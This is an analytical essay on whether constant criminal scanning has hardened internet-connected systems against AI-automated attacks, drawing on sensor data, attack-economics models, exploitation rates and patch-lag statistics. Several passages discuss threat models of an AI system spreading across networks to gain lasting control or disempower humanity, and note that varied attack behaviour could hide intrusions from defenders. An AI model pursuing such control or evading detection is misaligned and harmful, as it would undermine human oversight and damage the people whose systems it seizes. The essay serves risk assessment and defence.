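# Does everyday cybercrime prepare computer systems for AI-automated attacks?

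## The argument that constant attack has already hardened the internet

Criminals have attacked internet-connected computers around the clock for decades, mostly with programs that run unattended and try one machine after another. Some people who write about computer security and artificial intelligence (AI) argue that machines that have withstood this for years must be fairly secure, so attackers equipped with AI would find few weaknesses left to exploit. The argument is relevant to how much a hospital or a town council should fear AI-assisted crime, and to the more remote question of whether an AI system could gain lasting control of a large part of a society's computers through networks.

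### Basic terms

A school's print server is a small computer that receives documents from the classrooms and passes them to the printers. If a mistake in its software lets a stranger give it orders, that mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses the flaw. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it normally releases a repair, or patch, and publishes a notice. The flaw is then a known vulnerability, also called an "n-day". If attackers used it before the maker released the patch, it was a zero-day.

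Hardening a system means changing it to make it harder to break into. Examples include installing patches, replacing the factory password, and putting a school's print server on a separate network from the pupils' records. Patches only help once someone installs them, and a school may rely on one technician who looks after four buildings.

If the technician never gets round to it, a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human help, could arrive from another school's print server and move on to a third. Or a criminal could add the machine to a botnet, a set of compromised devices under one operator's control. It would still print while it sent spam at night, and probably nobody at the school would notice. Print servers like this belong to the long tail, the many systems that are old, obscure, small or poorly maintained, each worth little to an attacker alone.

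### What reaches a connected machine

Profit-seeking criminals and the scripts they run constantly attack computers on the internet. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, wrote in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026) that an empty web server set up only to log connections would likely receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. The figure is Hutchins's estimate, given without measurements. Some attempts come from machines infected with Mirai, malware that first appeared in 2016 and takes over cameras, video recorders and routers to form botnets. Others come from programs that try stolen passwords or look for known vulnerabilities. Some still come from WannaCry, because the switch that stopped its ransom function did not stop it from copying itself.

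Sensor networks give firmer and lower numbers. NICT, Japan's national institute for communications research, monitors 284,305 internet addresses that no computer uses. In 2025 they received about 701 billion packets, the small units in which data crosses the internet. Each address received about 2.5 million, or roughly 6,900 a day, compared with about 528,000 in all of 2016. NICT attributed 55 percent of the total to surveys. These came from security companies and universities mapping the internet, and from heavy scanners that NICT could not identify but classed as surveys because of their volume and breadth. The rest, which NICT treats as attack-related, comes to about 3,100 packets per address per day, or one every half minute. The survey share may include some of the widest scans by criminals.

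Sensors run by Japan's National Police Agency counted 9,606 suspicious accesses per address per day in 2025, more than double the 4,192 in 2019. The figure rose to about 13,700 in the first half of 2026, some 50 percent above a year earlier, according to Jiji Press's *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026). These counts are far below Hutchins's hundreds of thousands, and differences in method may explain part of the gap. Password guessing can begin only after a server responds, so an unused address, which never responds, receives only initial connection attempts.

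A looser definition of an attack can produce almost any count. Cloudflare (2026), whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, reports more than 230 billion "threats" a day. Hutchins remarks that when security chiefs speak of billions of attacks on their firm, they usually mean this background noise.

The hardening argument depends more on what the attack traffic contains than on how much of it there is, and much of it is old. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026), which draws on another Japanese sensor network, again finds that the most common scans look for Telnet, an outdated remote-login service, and that some of them carry Mirai's fingerprint. NICT also ranks Telnet first, though its share fell from 27.1 percent in 2023 to 14.4 percent in 2025 as botnets spread their scans over more kinds of device. The *2026 State of the Edge Report* (2026), from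 the security company GreyNoise, analyses 2.97 billion malicious sessions from the second half of 2025. Of these, 7.3 million targeted vulnerabilities from before 2015, four times as many as targeted vulnerabilities from 2023 and 2024, and most of the 7.3 million targeted a single flaw from 1999. A machine can withstand a great deal of such traffic without ever having been closely examined.

### Four premises

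Set out step by step, the argument has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Criminals try nearly everything that is connected.
2. Being attacked leads to repair.
3. What survives human attackers also resists automated attackers, meaning AI systems that carry out most steps of an attack and adapt to each target, with or without a human directing them.
4. Mass compromise is therefore infeasible, and a networked takeover, which is lasting control of a large share of a society's computers gained through networks, is more infeasible still.

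The opposing view is that many systems are intact because nobody has found them worth attacking. On this view, they are "secure by apathy" and lose that protection once an attack costs almost nothing.

When competent attacks are rare, survival alone is weak evidence that a system is hardened. Suppose the print server is so weak that any competent attempt would succeed, and that the chance of such an attempt in a given year is one in a thousand. The weak server survives the year with probability 0.999, and a perfectly hardened one with probability 1, so survival is only about 1.001 times as likely for the hardened server. If the chance of a competent attempt were 99 in 100, survival would be 100 times as likely for the hardened server.

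The sensor data support the claim that criminals try nearly everything, if trying means making contact. NICT concludes that operators now run exposed devices on the assumption that strangers probe them constantly. But the sensors sit on addresses with nothing behind them, so a probe doesn't show that the sender is interested in what is there. Hutchins accepts that everything gets contacted and describes this activity as picking off "the lowest hanging fruit". In the ransomware attacks that hurt companies most, automated campaigns often gain the first access, but people do most of the work of spreading through the network, and their hours are limited. The claim that criminals try nearly everything would be stronger if records showed skilled intruders regularly working through small and obscure systems, and weaker if large numbers of machines had known vulnerabilities that nobody had ever used.

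Microsoft is the best historical case for the claim that attacks lead to repair. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Jason Healey (2026) recalls leading an investment bank's response to the worms of the early 2000s, which used flaws in Microsoft's software. Companies and policymakers pushed Microsoft to change. About 8,500 employees stopped work on new Windows features, and security engineers spent two months retraining the staff to design secure software. Vulnerability fell across the whole system. But the case is narrow because one supplier repaired products that nearly everyone used, rather than thousands of owners each repairing their own. Amateurs seeking amusement or bragging rights also carried out many of the attacks, at a time when, as Healey notes, break-ins offered no easy way to make money.

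A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the post *The primary sources of near term cybersecurity risk*, takes the optimistic view further, arguing that unhackable computer systems are possible and that society has been moving towards them. But the commenter also expects break-ins to increase over the next few years, so this long-term optimism offers little reassurance about the machines now in use.

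Hutchins rejects the claim that constant attack has already led organisations to repair their weaknesses. He believes ransomware crews have not bothered to automate the later stages of their attacks because they already succeed often enough by hand. Organisations put business function ahead of security and leave old weaknesses in place, including powerful accounts that staff use carelessly and passwords shared across many machines.

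NICT's observations of household devices support the same conclusion. On most days of 2025 it saw between 20,000 and 60,000 Mirai-infected hosts worldwide, nine years after the malware appeared. Around May 2025, one botnet, RapperBot, stopped targeting certain makers' video recorders, and another, MountBot, began targeting them. NICT's figures count addresses, so a device whose address changes can appear several times. When the number of hosts in Japan with another type of infection jumped to about 12,700 in a day, NICT checked more closely and found only about 600 newly seen recorders of the model concerned. Japan's Mirai count has been falling, while its count of other bots has risen. A fair test of the premise would compare owners who suffered an attack with similar owners who did not, to see which group made more repairs and how soon.

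The bluntest statement of the premise about automated attackers comes from a reader signing as "anon", who was replying to *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* on the blog Schneier on Security. In that post, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that AI separates ability from skill, so that people who understand little about computers can now do serious damage to them. Anon replied that the growing number of unskilled attackers makes no difference, because defences that stop one of them stop them all, and that if one can get in, so can the rest, unless the first shuts the others out.

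This argument holds as long as every attacker uses the same tools, because a thousand copies of one exploit will all fail against a patched flaw. It no longer holds if AI attackers adapt to what they find, or if they spend hours on machines that no human would have spent ten minutes on.

Hutchins argues that AI automates techniques defenders already know, so the same basic measures stop a person and a program. Even an intruder who arrives through a zero-day, he adds, must then take further steps that the defender can detect. This holds only where organisations have put the basic measures in place, and his own account of corporate networks suggests that many have not. Healey, by contrast, predicts that AI will find tens of thousands of new vulnerabilities faster than anyone can patch them, and that for some years the internet will resemble that of the worm era. He expects that the best AI-assisted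 defences will mostly not cover hospital equipment, industrial controls and home routers.

Trials of human and automated attackers against the same networks would provide direct evidence on this disagreement. The premise would be stronger if the automated attackers got stuck where competent people did, and weaker if they got into networks that had kept people out or found serious flaws in software that people have examined for decades.

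### Three outcomes that the debate runs together

Whether the conclusion is plausible depends on what "mass compromise" and "takeover" mean, and writers on both sides slide between three different things.

One is a large number of break-ins. According to Hutchins, the Emotet botnet held 1.6 million systems when police took it down in January 2021. Its operators used those machines to send spam, so they had good reason to keep them running.

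Prolonged disruption of services is another, and it can happen without anyone directing it. The SQL Slammer worm of January 2003 carried no malicious payload, but its traffic and the need to patch against it led Healey's bank to disconnect from the internet for a week.

Lasting control is harder to get than either, because the intruder must keep the machines while their owners, the manufacturers and the police try to take them back. The RapperBot botnet shows how quickly an operator can lose control. When NICT took over an internet name that the botnet's software was looking for, about 60,000 infected hosts appeared in the logs. The botnet's command servers went silent on August 7, 2025, at about the time the US Justice Department announced charges against its operator, and NICT thinks the charges were probably the reason.

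The forum post *How important is AI hacking as LLMs advance* makes a pessimistic argument that blurs the difference between break-ins and the disempowerment of humanity. It cites computer viruses with millions of copies, and the very large Bredolab botnet, as precedents for an AI system that spreads across the internet and disempowers humanity, but they are precedents only for the break-ins. The Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* recounts a fuller scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI's powers include hacking software across the world, manipulating people, amassing wealth and developing weapons. Better-patched computers would help only against the hacking.

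Optimists make the opposite mistake. Some contributors to AI-safety forums argue that popular writing exaggerates how insecure computers are, because only successful attacks make the news. This is a reasonable point about how often break-ins happen, but it doesn't settle what a successful intruder could keep control of. Hutchins denies that a "cyber-apocalypse" is near, but his forecast is about crime and espionage and doesn't consider an AI system seeking control for itself.

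So the two halves of the conclusion need separate evidence. A single fast outbreak across today's patched and varied systems would refute the claim that mass compromise is infeasible, even if defenders cleaned it up within a week, but it wouldn't refute the claim about takeover. That claim would be in doubt if an intruder kept control of a large share of a country's machines for months after the defenders knew, and it would gain support if large intrusions kept ending soon after discovery, however many machines they involved.

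## How criminals choose targets, and what they leave alone

Criminals contact nearly every machine on the internet, since a script can do that at almost no cost. Breaking into a machine and making money from it takes more effort, so someone who does this for a living has to consider whether a given machine is worth it. Around 2010, security researchers began to study this tradeoff and concluded that most machines aren't worth the effort.

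### Why most people escape attacks that would work

Cormac Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the whole internet cannot fit the model used in much writing on computer security, where one defender faces one attacker who tries everything until something works. About two billion people were online when he wrote, so even two million attackers, roughly a third of the number of software developers in the world, would have had a thousand users each. Most users also ignored most security advice without coming to regular harm, which is hard to explain if each of them faced a determined attacker.

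Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains it by the need to make a profit. If G is the gain from an attack and C its cost, the average gain over all attempts, including the failures, has to exceed the cost:

E{G} − C > 0

C includes the cost of finding victims, breaking in and turning access into money. Who gets attacked depends on how C grows with the number of victims, N. In what Herley calls a scalable attack, doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, so C(2N) is far smaller than 2 × C(N). Phishing email is the usual example. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a news report on a talk by Herley, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million once the sender's equipment is running. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to N. A criminal who researches each victim's job and family before writing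 to them spends about as long on the thousandth victim as on the first.

People see scalable attacks every day, but Herley counts them as a minority of known attack types, because a single step that needs a person's attention makes an attack non-scalable. Nobody can attack millions of people without being noticed, so a scalable attack also alerts defenders and attracts competitors.

An attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people, so must find richer ones. Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that this rules out nearly everyone as a target, because wealth and fame are so concentrated that only a small minority have more than the average.

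Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a mass attack must be profitable on average across everyone it targets, so criminals may leave alone even targets that look easy. For example, knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account. But finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, and the criminal cannot tell in advance which names will work. Careful users lower the average return, which gives careless users some protection. A weakness can therefore be real and widely known without anyone finding it worth using.

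Herley shows why it is difficult for a criminal to pick out the few good targets. Suppose that one target in 10,000 is worthwhile, and that the criminal breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. The criminal then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times (1/20 divided by 1/10,000) as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. For comparison, Herley cites screening mammograms, which after decades of work come back positive about 14.5 times as often for women with cancer as for women without it. A criminal with a weaker sign can still limit attacks to the clearest cases, but will then miss most of the worthwhile targets.

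Even a successful break-in may bring in very little. Herley reports that hijacked computers in developed countries sold for $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each, so a minute of skilled work on an ordinary home computer would lose money. Banks could also reverse a transfer out of a stolen account, so thieves needed helpers to pass the money on irreversibly, and each helper could be used for only one or two transfers.

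The prices are old, and ransomware has since weakened Herley's case that access is hard to turn into money, at least for organisations that cannot work without their data. A criminal who locks someone's files can charge the owner to unlock them and doesn't have to find another buyer. Herley mentions ransomware in one sentence, as a strategy that works best on people without good backups. His argument about costs doesn't depend on the prices. In the published version, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, he concludes that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted", which directly contradicts the hardening argument.

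### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Herley reasons from the fact that most users come to no harm, but that fact alone can't show why they are safe. Records of actual attacks are a better test. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) used such records in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* to study why mass attackers exploit so few of the vulnerabilities available to them. The paper does not cover specialised groups that pursue a handful of valuable targets.

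Their explanation is that writing a reliable exploit takes a lot of skilled work at the start, while keeping an existing one going costs very little. A "work-averse" attacker will therefore stay with an old exploit until patching has worn down its returns. Allodi and colleagues turn this into a formula for the best time to switch. Of N systems, the attacker's present exploits can reach a share θ. Owners patch at a rate λ, so after a time t the number still open is Nθe^(−λt). A new exploit costs C to build, earns r per system, and opens up an additional share Δθ that the old exploits could not reach. With δ as the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, the best time to introduce it is

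T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N]

Attackers wait longer to adopt a new exploit if it is expensive, and adopt it sooner if it lets them reach many more systems. If the old and new exploits use flaws in the same version of a program, every system open to the new one was already open to the old one. The number of newly reachable systems, Δθ, is then zero, and the attacker has little reason to do the work.

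Allodi and colleagues draw three main predictions from the model. Mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and be slow to take up new exploits. At the discount rates economists usually assume, they will take more than about 100 days to do so.

They tested this on data that the security company Symantec had gathered from customers who agreed to share it, covering more than a million computers for up to three years each. The data contained 1,573 different attack signatures, which are patterns Symantec's software uses to recognise attacks. The researchers dropped 112 of these because they could match more than one vulnerability. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are actually 2.3 million observations, each pairing an earlier attack with a later one on the same kind of machine.

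In every category of software, the later attack most often used the same vulnerability as the earlier one. It took about 800 days for a machine to become more likely to face an attack on a new vulnerability than on the old one, and about a fifth of attack pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. Attackers who switched to a new vulnerability in browser plug-ins mostly switched to a different version of the program too, as the model implies. The results for server software were mixed, with no clear difference between changes of version and new vulnerabilities in the same version.

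Internet Explorer was the exception, because attackers used two different flaws in version 7. Allodi and colleagues compared the published exploit code for the two flaws and found that the second exploit was essentially the first, rearranged and with different variable names, so it had taken almost no effort to write. When they removed this pair from the data, the predicted pattern returned.

As Allodi and colleagues say, the case looks like an exception to the theory but fits it. It is also the best hint in the data of what happens when exploits become easy to produce, because attackers then adopted a second flaw that brought them hardly any new victims. This is consistent with the formula. Allodi and colleagues note that as C falls towards zero, their attacker becomes the textbook attacker again, who may use any vulnerability at any time.

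The study is limited by its data, which date from July 2013 or earlier and come from one company's customers. They contain only attacks that Symantec's software could recognise, so successful attacks that used new methods may be missing. The researchers couldn't tell which attacks came from the same person, and their regressions account for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Other explanations for the results are also possible. Perhaps only a few people can write exploits, or perhaps criminals have trouble finding suppliers for the parts of an attack. Allodi and colleagues think a shortage of exploit writers is unlikely, because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they can't rule it out.

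The hardening argument hardly depends on which explanation is right. Each implies that flaws go unused because attackers are short of time, skill or contacts, rather than because anybody has repaired them. If one old exploit still gets criminals into a program, they may not try its other flaws for years, and the owner learns nothing about those flaws from the program's survival.

### How many published vulnerabilities attackers use

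The best current estimate is that attackers exploit about 1.6 percent of vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examined some 103,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026 and found that about 1,600 had been used in known attacks by October 28, 2026. It also counted how many of the vulnerabilities had public exploit code, a working demonstration that anyone can download.

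| Maker of the software | Vulnerabilities | Known attacks | Public exploit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 large US organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft | 9,246 | 2.39% | 4.61% |
| 26 other large non-Chinese firms | 5,287 | 1.42% | 2.53% |
| Chinese firms | 3,906 | 1.61% | 2.25% |
| All other makers | 84,790 | 1.49% | 4.75% |

Criminals also attack the products of small makers. The last row mixes companies such as Samsung and Siemens with website plug-in developers, and its rate of attack is about the same as that of the 26 large firms. But the row's final column shows that attackers leave many flaws alone, including ones for which they wouldn't have had to write the exploit. Even if every exploited flaw in the row had public exploit code, more than two thirds of the flaws with such code would have no known attack.

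Other counts differ widely. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre found public evidence of exploitation for 3,690 of the 418,263 vulnerabilities in a database, or 0.9 percent. The database includes vulnerabilities from years when nobody kept systematic lists of exploited flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA started its list, the KEV catalog, only in November 2021. The highest estimates come from sensor data. In *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, the security research firm Cyentia puts the share at about 6 percent of 237,687 published vulnerabilities, and Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, still gives 5 to 7 percent.

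The gap probably comes partly from what each method counts. A sensor can record a single unsuccessful attempt, while many catalogue entries depend on someone noticing an attack and reporting it. Older vulnerabilities have also had more time to attract an attacker than those Mosk followed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out that a lack of evidence of exploitation doesn't establish that none took place, so any of these figures may be too low.

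Even if attackers have exploited 6 percent of published flaws, they have left the great majority unused, and most of those they do exploit appear in few organisations. Cyentia found that half of all exploited vulnerabilities appeared in no more than 0.02 percent of organisations, and that fewer than 5 percent appeared in more than one organisation in ten. About 38 percent of the exploitation attempts it recorded targeted flaws more than ten years old, which is broadly consistent with the work-averse model.

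These figures are shares of vulnerabilities, whereas the hardening argument is about machines. One flaw in a popular router can expose more devices than a thousand flaws in obscure plug-ins, so the figures don't show that criminals have ignored 98 percent of computers. They support the narrower conclusion that a typical machine has faced attempts on a small and fairly old selection of known flaws, and that its owner has learned little about how it would withstand the rest.

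### When finding a flaw becomes cheap

If costs hold attackers back, the natural question is what happens when costs fall. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, took it up in May 2025, when large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, were much weaker than they are now. They start from a simple equation:

value = (profit per system × systems affected) − cost of the exploit

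The cost of an exploit includes both finding the vulnerability and writing working code to exploit it. Suppose a program runs on 5,000 systems and an attacker could make $20 from each, or $100,000 in all. If the exploit costs $150,000, the attack loses $50,000, so a criminal seeking profit wouldn't attempt it. If the exploit costs $5,000, the same attack earns $95,000, even though the program is no weaker and its users have done nothing differently. The number of systems needed to break even has dropped from 7,500 to 250.

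This would explain why criminals have left the long tail of rarely used programs alone, even though these programs are poorly defended. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, Carlini and colleagues argue, but not a thousand times less. Human attackers therefore go after popular software, which is also the best protected. A language model could change this by searching large numbers of rarely used programs for simple mistakes. It wouldn't need to be very reliable, because if a tenth of its exploits fail because the flaw the model reported doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the proceeds.

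Carlini and colleagues also expected models to lower the cost of dealing with each victim. They observe that criminals have had to choose between attacking millions of people in the same crude way and taking pains over a few. Ransomware became popular because it needs no knowledge of the victim beyond the fact that people want their files back. A program that could read what it finds on each machine could tailor its demands to the owner, which would raise the profit per system in the equation as well as reduce the labour.

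In 2025 they could still write that models were worse than expert humans at finding and exploiting flaws, and that attacks on the best-protected software were out of reach. Within a year, that was no longer true. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits for them with little human help. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave early access through Project Glasswing to a group of large American organisations, the same 13 as in the first row of the table, so that they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. By June these organisations were disclosing more than four times as many vulnerabilities a month as their 2025 average. The cost of finding flaws had fallen sharply, but the first large effect was that the makers of some of the world's most widely used software found more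 flaws in it.

Attacks did not rise along with the number of disclosed flaws. According to Mosk, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Public exploit code for their products grew by about two thirds, roughly in step with disclosures, so attackers had more to choose from but exploited about as many flaws as before. Mosk thinks this is to be expected if attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best return. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in attacks, but they do rule out a doubling.

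Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found the same thing across all software, using data from VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45 percent over the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by 10 percent, to 495. The ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to newly published ones fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent. Attackers were no more likely to exploit vulnerabilities that AI had helped to find than other vulnerabilities, and exploited 14 of the 1,061 found that way.

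None of this refutes Carlini and colleagues, who were writing about attackers with cheap tools. Criminals had no access to Mythos Preview in the months these studies cover. The catalogues are also weakest for obscure software. Mosk found that when attackers exploited flaws in Chinese products, mostly routers and cameras, half the cases took at least 175 days to come to light. For the Glasswing firms, more than half of the exploited flaws were already in use by the day of publication. If criminals had begun attacking obscure software in the summer of 2026, much of the evidence would not have appeared by October.

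Garrity reports one change that might be an early sign. Systems for managing websites accounted for a third of newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, a larger share than in the past. Many of these flaws were in plug-ins for the website software WordPress, which often come from small developers. But several security companies have also been assigning official identifiers to plug-in flaws on a large scale, and Garrity links the jump in exploited vulnerabilities since 2024 to their work. When more flaws are registered, more can be counted as exploited, so the trend could partly reflect more complete registration.

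### Apathy and restraint

The opposing view gets its name from David Manheim. His *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* argues that much of the modern world is "secure by apathy". Nobody is trying to break into an ordinary person's internet-connected alarm clock or a child's toy drone, so the makers can leave them insecure and usually nothing happens. This protection lasts only while hacking is fairly expensive and there are richer or easier targets. Manheim expects AI to end it. He thinks attackers will have the lead at first, even if AI favours defenders in the long run, and that with so many targets, a success rate of a couple of percent would cause more breaches than anyone could respond to.

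Manheim also points out that a price per machine leaves out one kind of value. A hacked refrigerator is of little use in itself, but it offers a way to reach a laptop on the same home network. An attacker with time to spare might therefore find an apparently worthless device worth the effort.

The essay proposes a mechanism and gives examples, but it doesn't measure how many devices are safe because criminals don't bother to attack them. Its examples may somewhat overstate the case, since a radio behind a home router is harder to reach from outside than a camera exposed directly to the internet, and criminals have been taking over exposed cameras for a decade. Manheim notes that only a small fraction of American losses to internet crime involved hacking, and that scams made up most of the rest. Those losses were nearly $20 billion a year in the FBI's figures and growing by around 40 percent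 annually.

Power grids and waterworks are valuable targets, since an attack on them could do enormous damage, but they aren't routinely sabotaged. In the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, guest author Steve Newman argues that this is more because potential attackers hold back than because the systems are secure. The states most capable of attacking them don't want to cause visible damage. Newman calls this a "cyberattack overhang", meaning harm that attackers could do but so far have not done. He worries that AI will enable groups with less to lose from retaliation to carry out such attacks.

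His best evidence is Volt Typhoon, the name US agencies use for a Chinese operation inside American infrastructure. The agencies reported that the intruders had gained lasting access to networks in sectors such as energy and water, apparently to prepare for disruptive attacks. The intruders did not carry out those attacks, so anyone who assumed the networks had withstood intrusion because service continued would have been wrong.

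The Volt Typhoon intrusions don't show how far restraint explains the lack of destructive attacks on utilities. An intruder who gets into a utility's network but doesn't try to cause lasting physical damage may be unwilling to do so, or may be unable. Criminals also don't show such restraint. In 2021, a ransomware attack led to the shutdown of a major fuel pipeline on the US East Coast for several days, and drivers in several states queued for petrol.

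Still, Herley and Carlini and colleagues write about attackers who want money, and being unprofitable protects a target only from them. A state does not need its intrusions to pay for themselves, and neither would an AI system that wanted control of computers for its own purposes. Such an attacker might have a use for a machine that criminals would find worthless, and would leave it alone only if the attack took more effort than it could spare.

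### Small organisations and the work after entry

Someone who runs computers for a small organisation may doubt that criminals are apathetic about small targets. Scanners probe systems at all hours, and ransomware crews extort small firms as well as large ones. Herley himself gives small American businesses as an example of targets that criminals might be exploiting profitably. Mosk's data also include cheap household devices, such as the routers and cameras that botnets take over in large numbers. On this view, criminals have been attacking the long tail of small targets for years, so AI would not be opening up a neglected group.

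The reply is right about the first stage of an attack. Gaining entry can be fully automated, and when it is, an attacker has no reason to skip small targets. The reply is also right about crimes that require only entry. A camera is useful to a botnet as soon as the botnet's program runs on it, so the operator can collect cameras without looking at any of them. For these attacks, it is nearly true that criminals try everything, though they use a short list of exploits.

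Extorting an organisation usually also takes the hands-on work inside its network that Marcus Hutchins describes. In Herley's terms, a non-scalable attack then follows a scalable one. Herley's remark that access is not the same as money applies especially here, because a crew may have working access to far more organisations than it has time to exploit. If so, the small organisations that suffer ransomware are the ones somebody chose to spend time on, and others may have been just as vulnerable.

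Whether a target is worth attacking can depend on the cost of the second stage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crew can expect $500 on average from a village dentist's network, and that the follow-up takes a person 20 hours at $50 an hour. The crew would lose $500, so it moves on. If a program could do the follow-up for $20, the crew would gain $480, and the dentist would become worth attacking even though the practice's security hadn't changed.

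Cheap follow-up would also reduce the need to choose targets carefully. In Herley's example, the criminal needed one success in 20 attempts to break even, so they had to find a sign 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. If attempts became so cheap that one success in 10,000 covered their cost, T would equal d, the required ratio would fall to 1, and the criminal could pick victims at random. The people whom targeted attacks pass over today are safe mainly because the required ratio is high.

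Automating the follow-up would also give defenders some advantage because, as Herley saw in every mass attack, large numbers of victims make an attack conspicuous. Thousands of similar intrusions would give security companies far more to study than a few dozen done by hand, unless the program varied its behaviour enough to hide the connection. Large organisations pay people to watch for warnings of such attacks. The dentist would have to rely on suppliers to notice the warnings and send out a fix, which someone would then have to install.

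## How long known flaws stay open

A software maker can publish a patch in a day, but someone still has to install it on every machine that needs it. Patch lag is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system. It matters to the hardening argument because a machine that has survived years of attacks with a published flaw still open hasn't been hardened against that flaw. Something else kept it safe, perhaps a firewall or a lack of interest among attackers.

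### How researchers measure patch lag

Security companies measure patch lag by repeatedly scanning the same machines. The scanner compares the software on each machine with a list of known vulnerabilities. If it finds a flaw on March 1 but not on April 1, somebody repaired it between those dates. Plotting the share of machines that still have the flaw against time gives a survival curve. The half-life is the time owners take to repair half of the machines.

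Suppose a school district has ten print servers with the same flaw. The technician repairs six of them, after 2, 4, 5, 9, 12 and 20 days, and never gets to the other four. The median repair time among the six is 7 days, and it would still be 7 days if the technician had neglected forty servers instead of four. A survival curve includes the unrepaired servers, so it shows that it took 12 days to repair half of the ten and that 40 percent still have the flaw a year later.

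Scan data covers only what a scanner detects. Organisations that pay for regular scans probably patch faster than those that don't, and small businesses such as a village dentist's practice will rarely appear in the data. A server missing from its owner's inventory may never appear either. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), a study by Qualys, which sells scanning and patching software, also excludes records classed as ignored, disabled or deleted, so the result would improve if an owner decided not to fix a flaw and marked it as ignored. Scans of the whole internet do reach small owners, but they detect only devices that respond from a public address.

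These gaps probably make repair look faster than it is. But a survival curve can also overstate the danger, because some of the unrepaired flaws it counts are of no use to an intruder. A scanner that checks version numbers will report a flaw as open even where another defence blocks every route to it. When Qualys tested flaws that it had scored as highly exploitable, only a fraction posed a real risk once it took such defences into account. Qualys sells these tests too, but the point is sound.

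### What Verizon's figures count

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which combines data from security firms, police forces and incident responders. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) says that the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon examined had fully repaired 26 percent of the vulnerabilities in CISA's KEV catalog of exploited flaws, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

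The 43-day median most likely covers only the repairs that organisations finished, as the 7-day figure for the print servers does. If it covered all the vulnerabilities, organisations would have fully repaired at least 50 percent of them, but they fully repaired only 26 percent. If the median covers only finished repairs, organisations had fully repaired about 13 percent of the vulnerabilities, half of the 26 percent, by day 43.

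The word "fully" also makes a large difference, because a vulnerability does not count as fully repaired if even one affected machine still has it. Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, instead counts each vulnerability on each machine separately, as an "instance". In the same twelve months, its customers closed 91.1 percent of KEV instances, and the median time from detection to closure was 9 days.

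Both results can be true, because patching most machines can still leave most flaws open somewhere. If every machine had a 91.1 percent chance of being repaired, independently of the others, a flaw present on 14 machines would disappear from all of them only 27 percent of the time (0.911^14). This is only an illustration, since machines in one organisation aren't independent and the two figures may cover different organisations. Verizon's stricter count is more relevant to an attack on one particular company, since the attacker needs only one open machine. The share of instances is a better guide to the risk of mass compromise.

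Organisations fully repaired a smaller share of their KEV vulnerabilities in 2025 mainly because they had more to repair. The median organisation had 16, up from 11 the year before. Multiplying by the shares above gives about 4.2 full repairs in each year (38 percent of 11, and 26 percent of 16). This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations did about as much repair as before while the list grew. Qualys found a similar pattern. Its median stayed at 9 days between 2024 and 2025, while the number of KEV instances rose from 296 million to 527 million. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), by the head of Qualys's threat research, adds that customers repaired 63.7 million instances before CISA had listed the flaw. That was 30 percent more than the year before, but the share of all instances repaired this early fell from 16.6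 to 12.1 percent.

AI probably had little to do with this. Verizon's researchers put more weight on the overload of patching than on AI help for attackers, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Their data end in October 2025, before what Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) calls the "explosion" in AI-assisted vulnerability research. The data also predate the latest frontier models, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The figures are best read as a baseline from a time when far fewer flaws were found, most of them by people.

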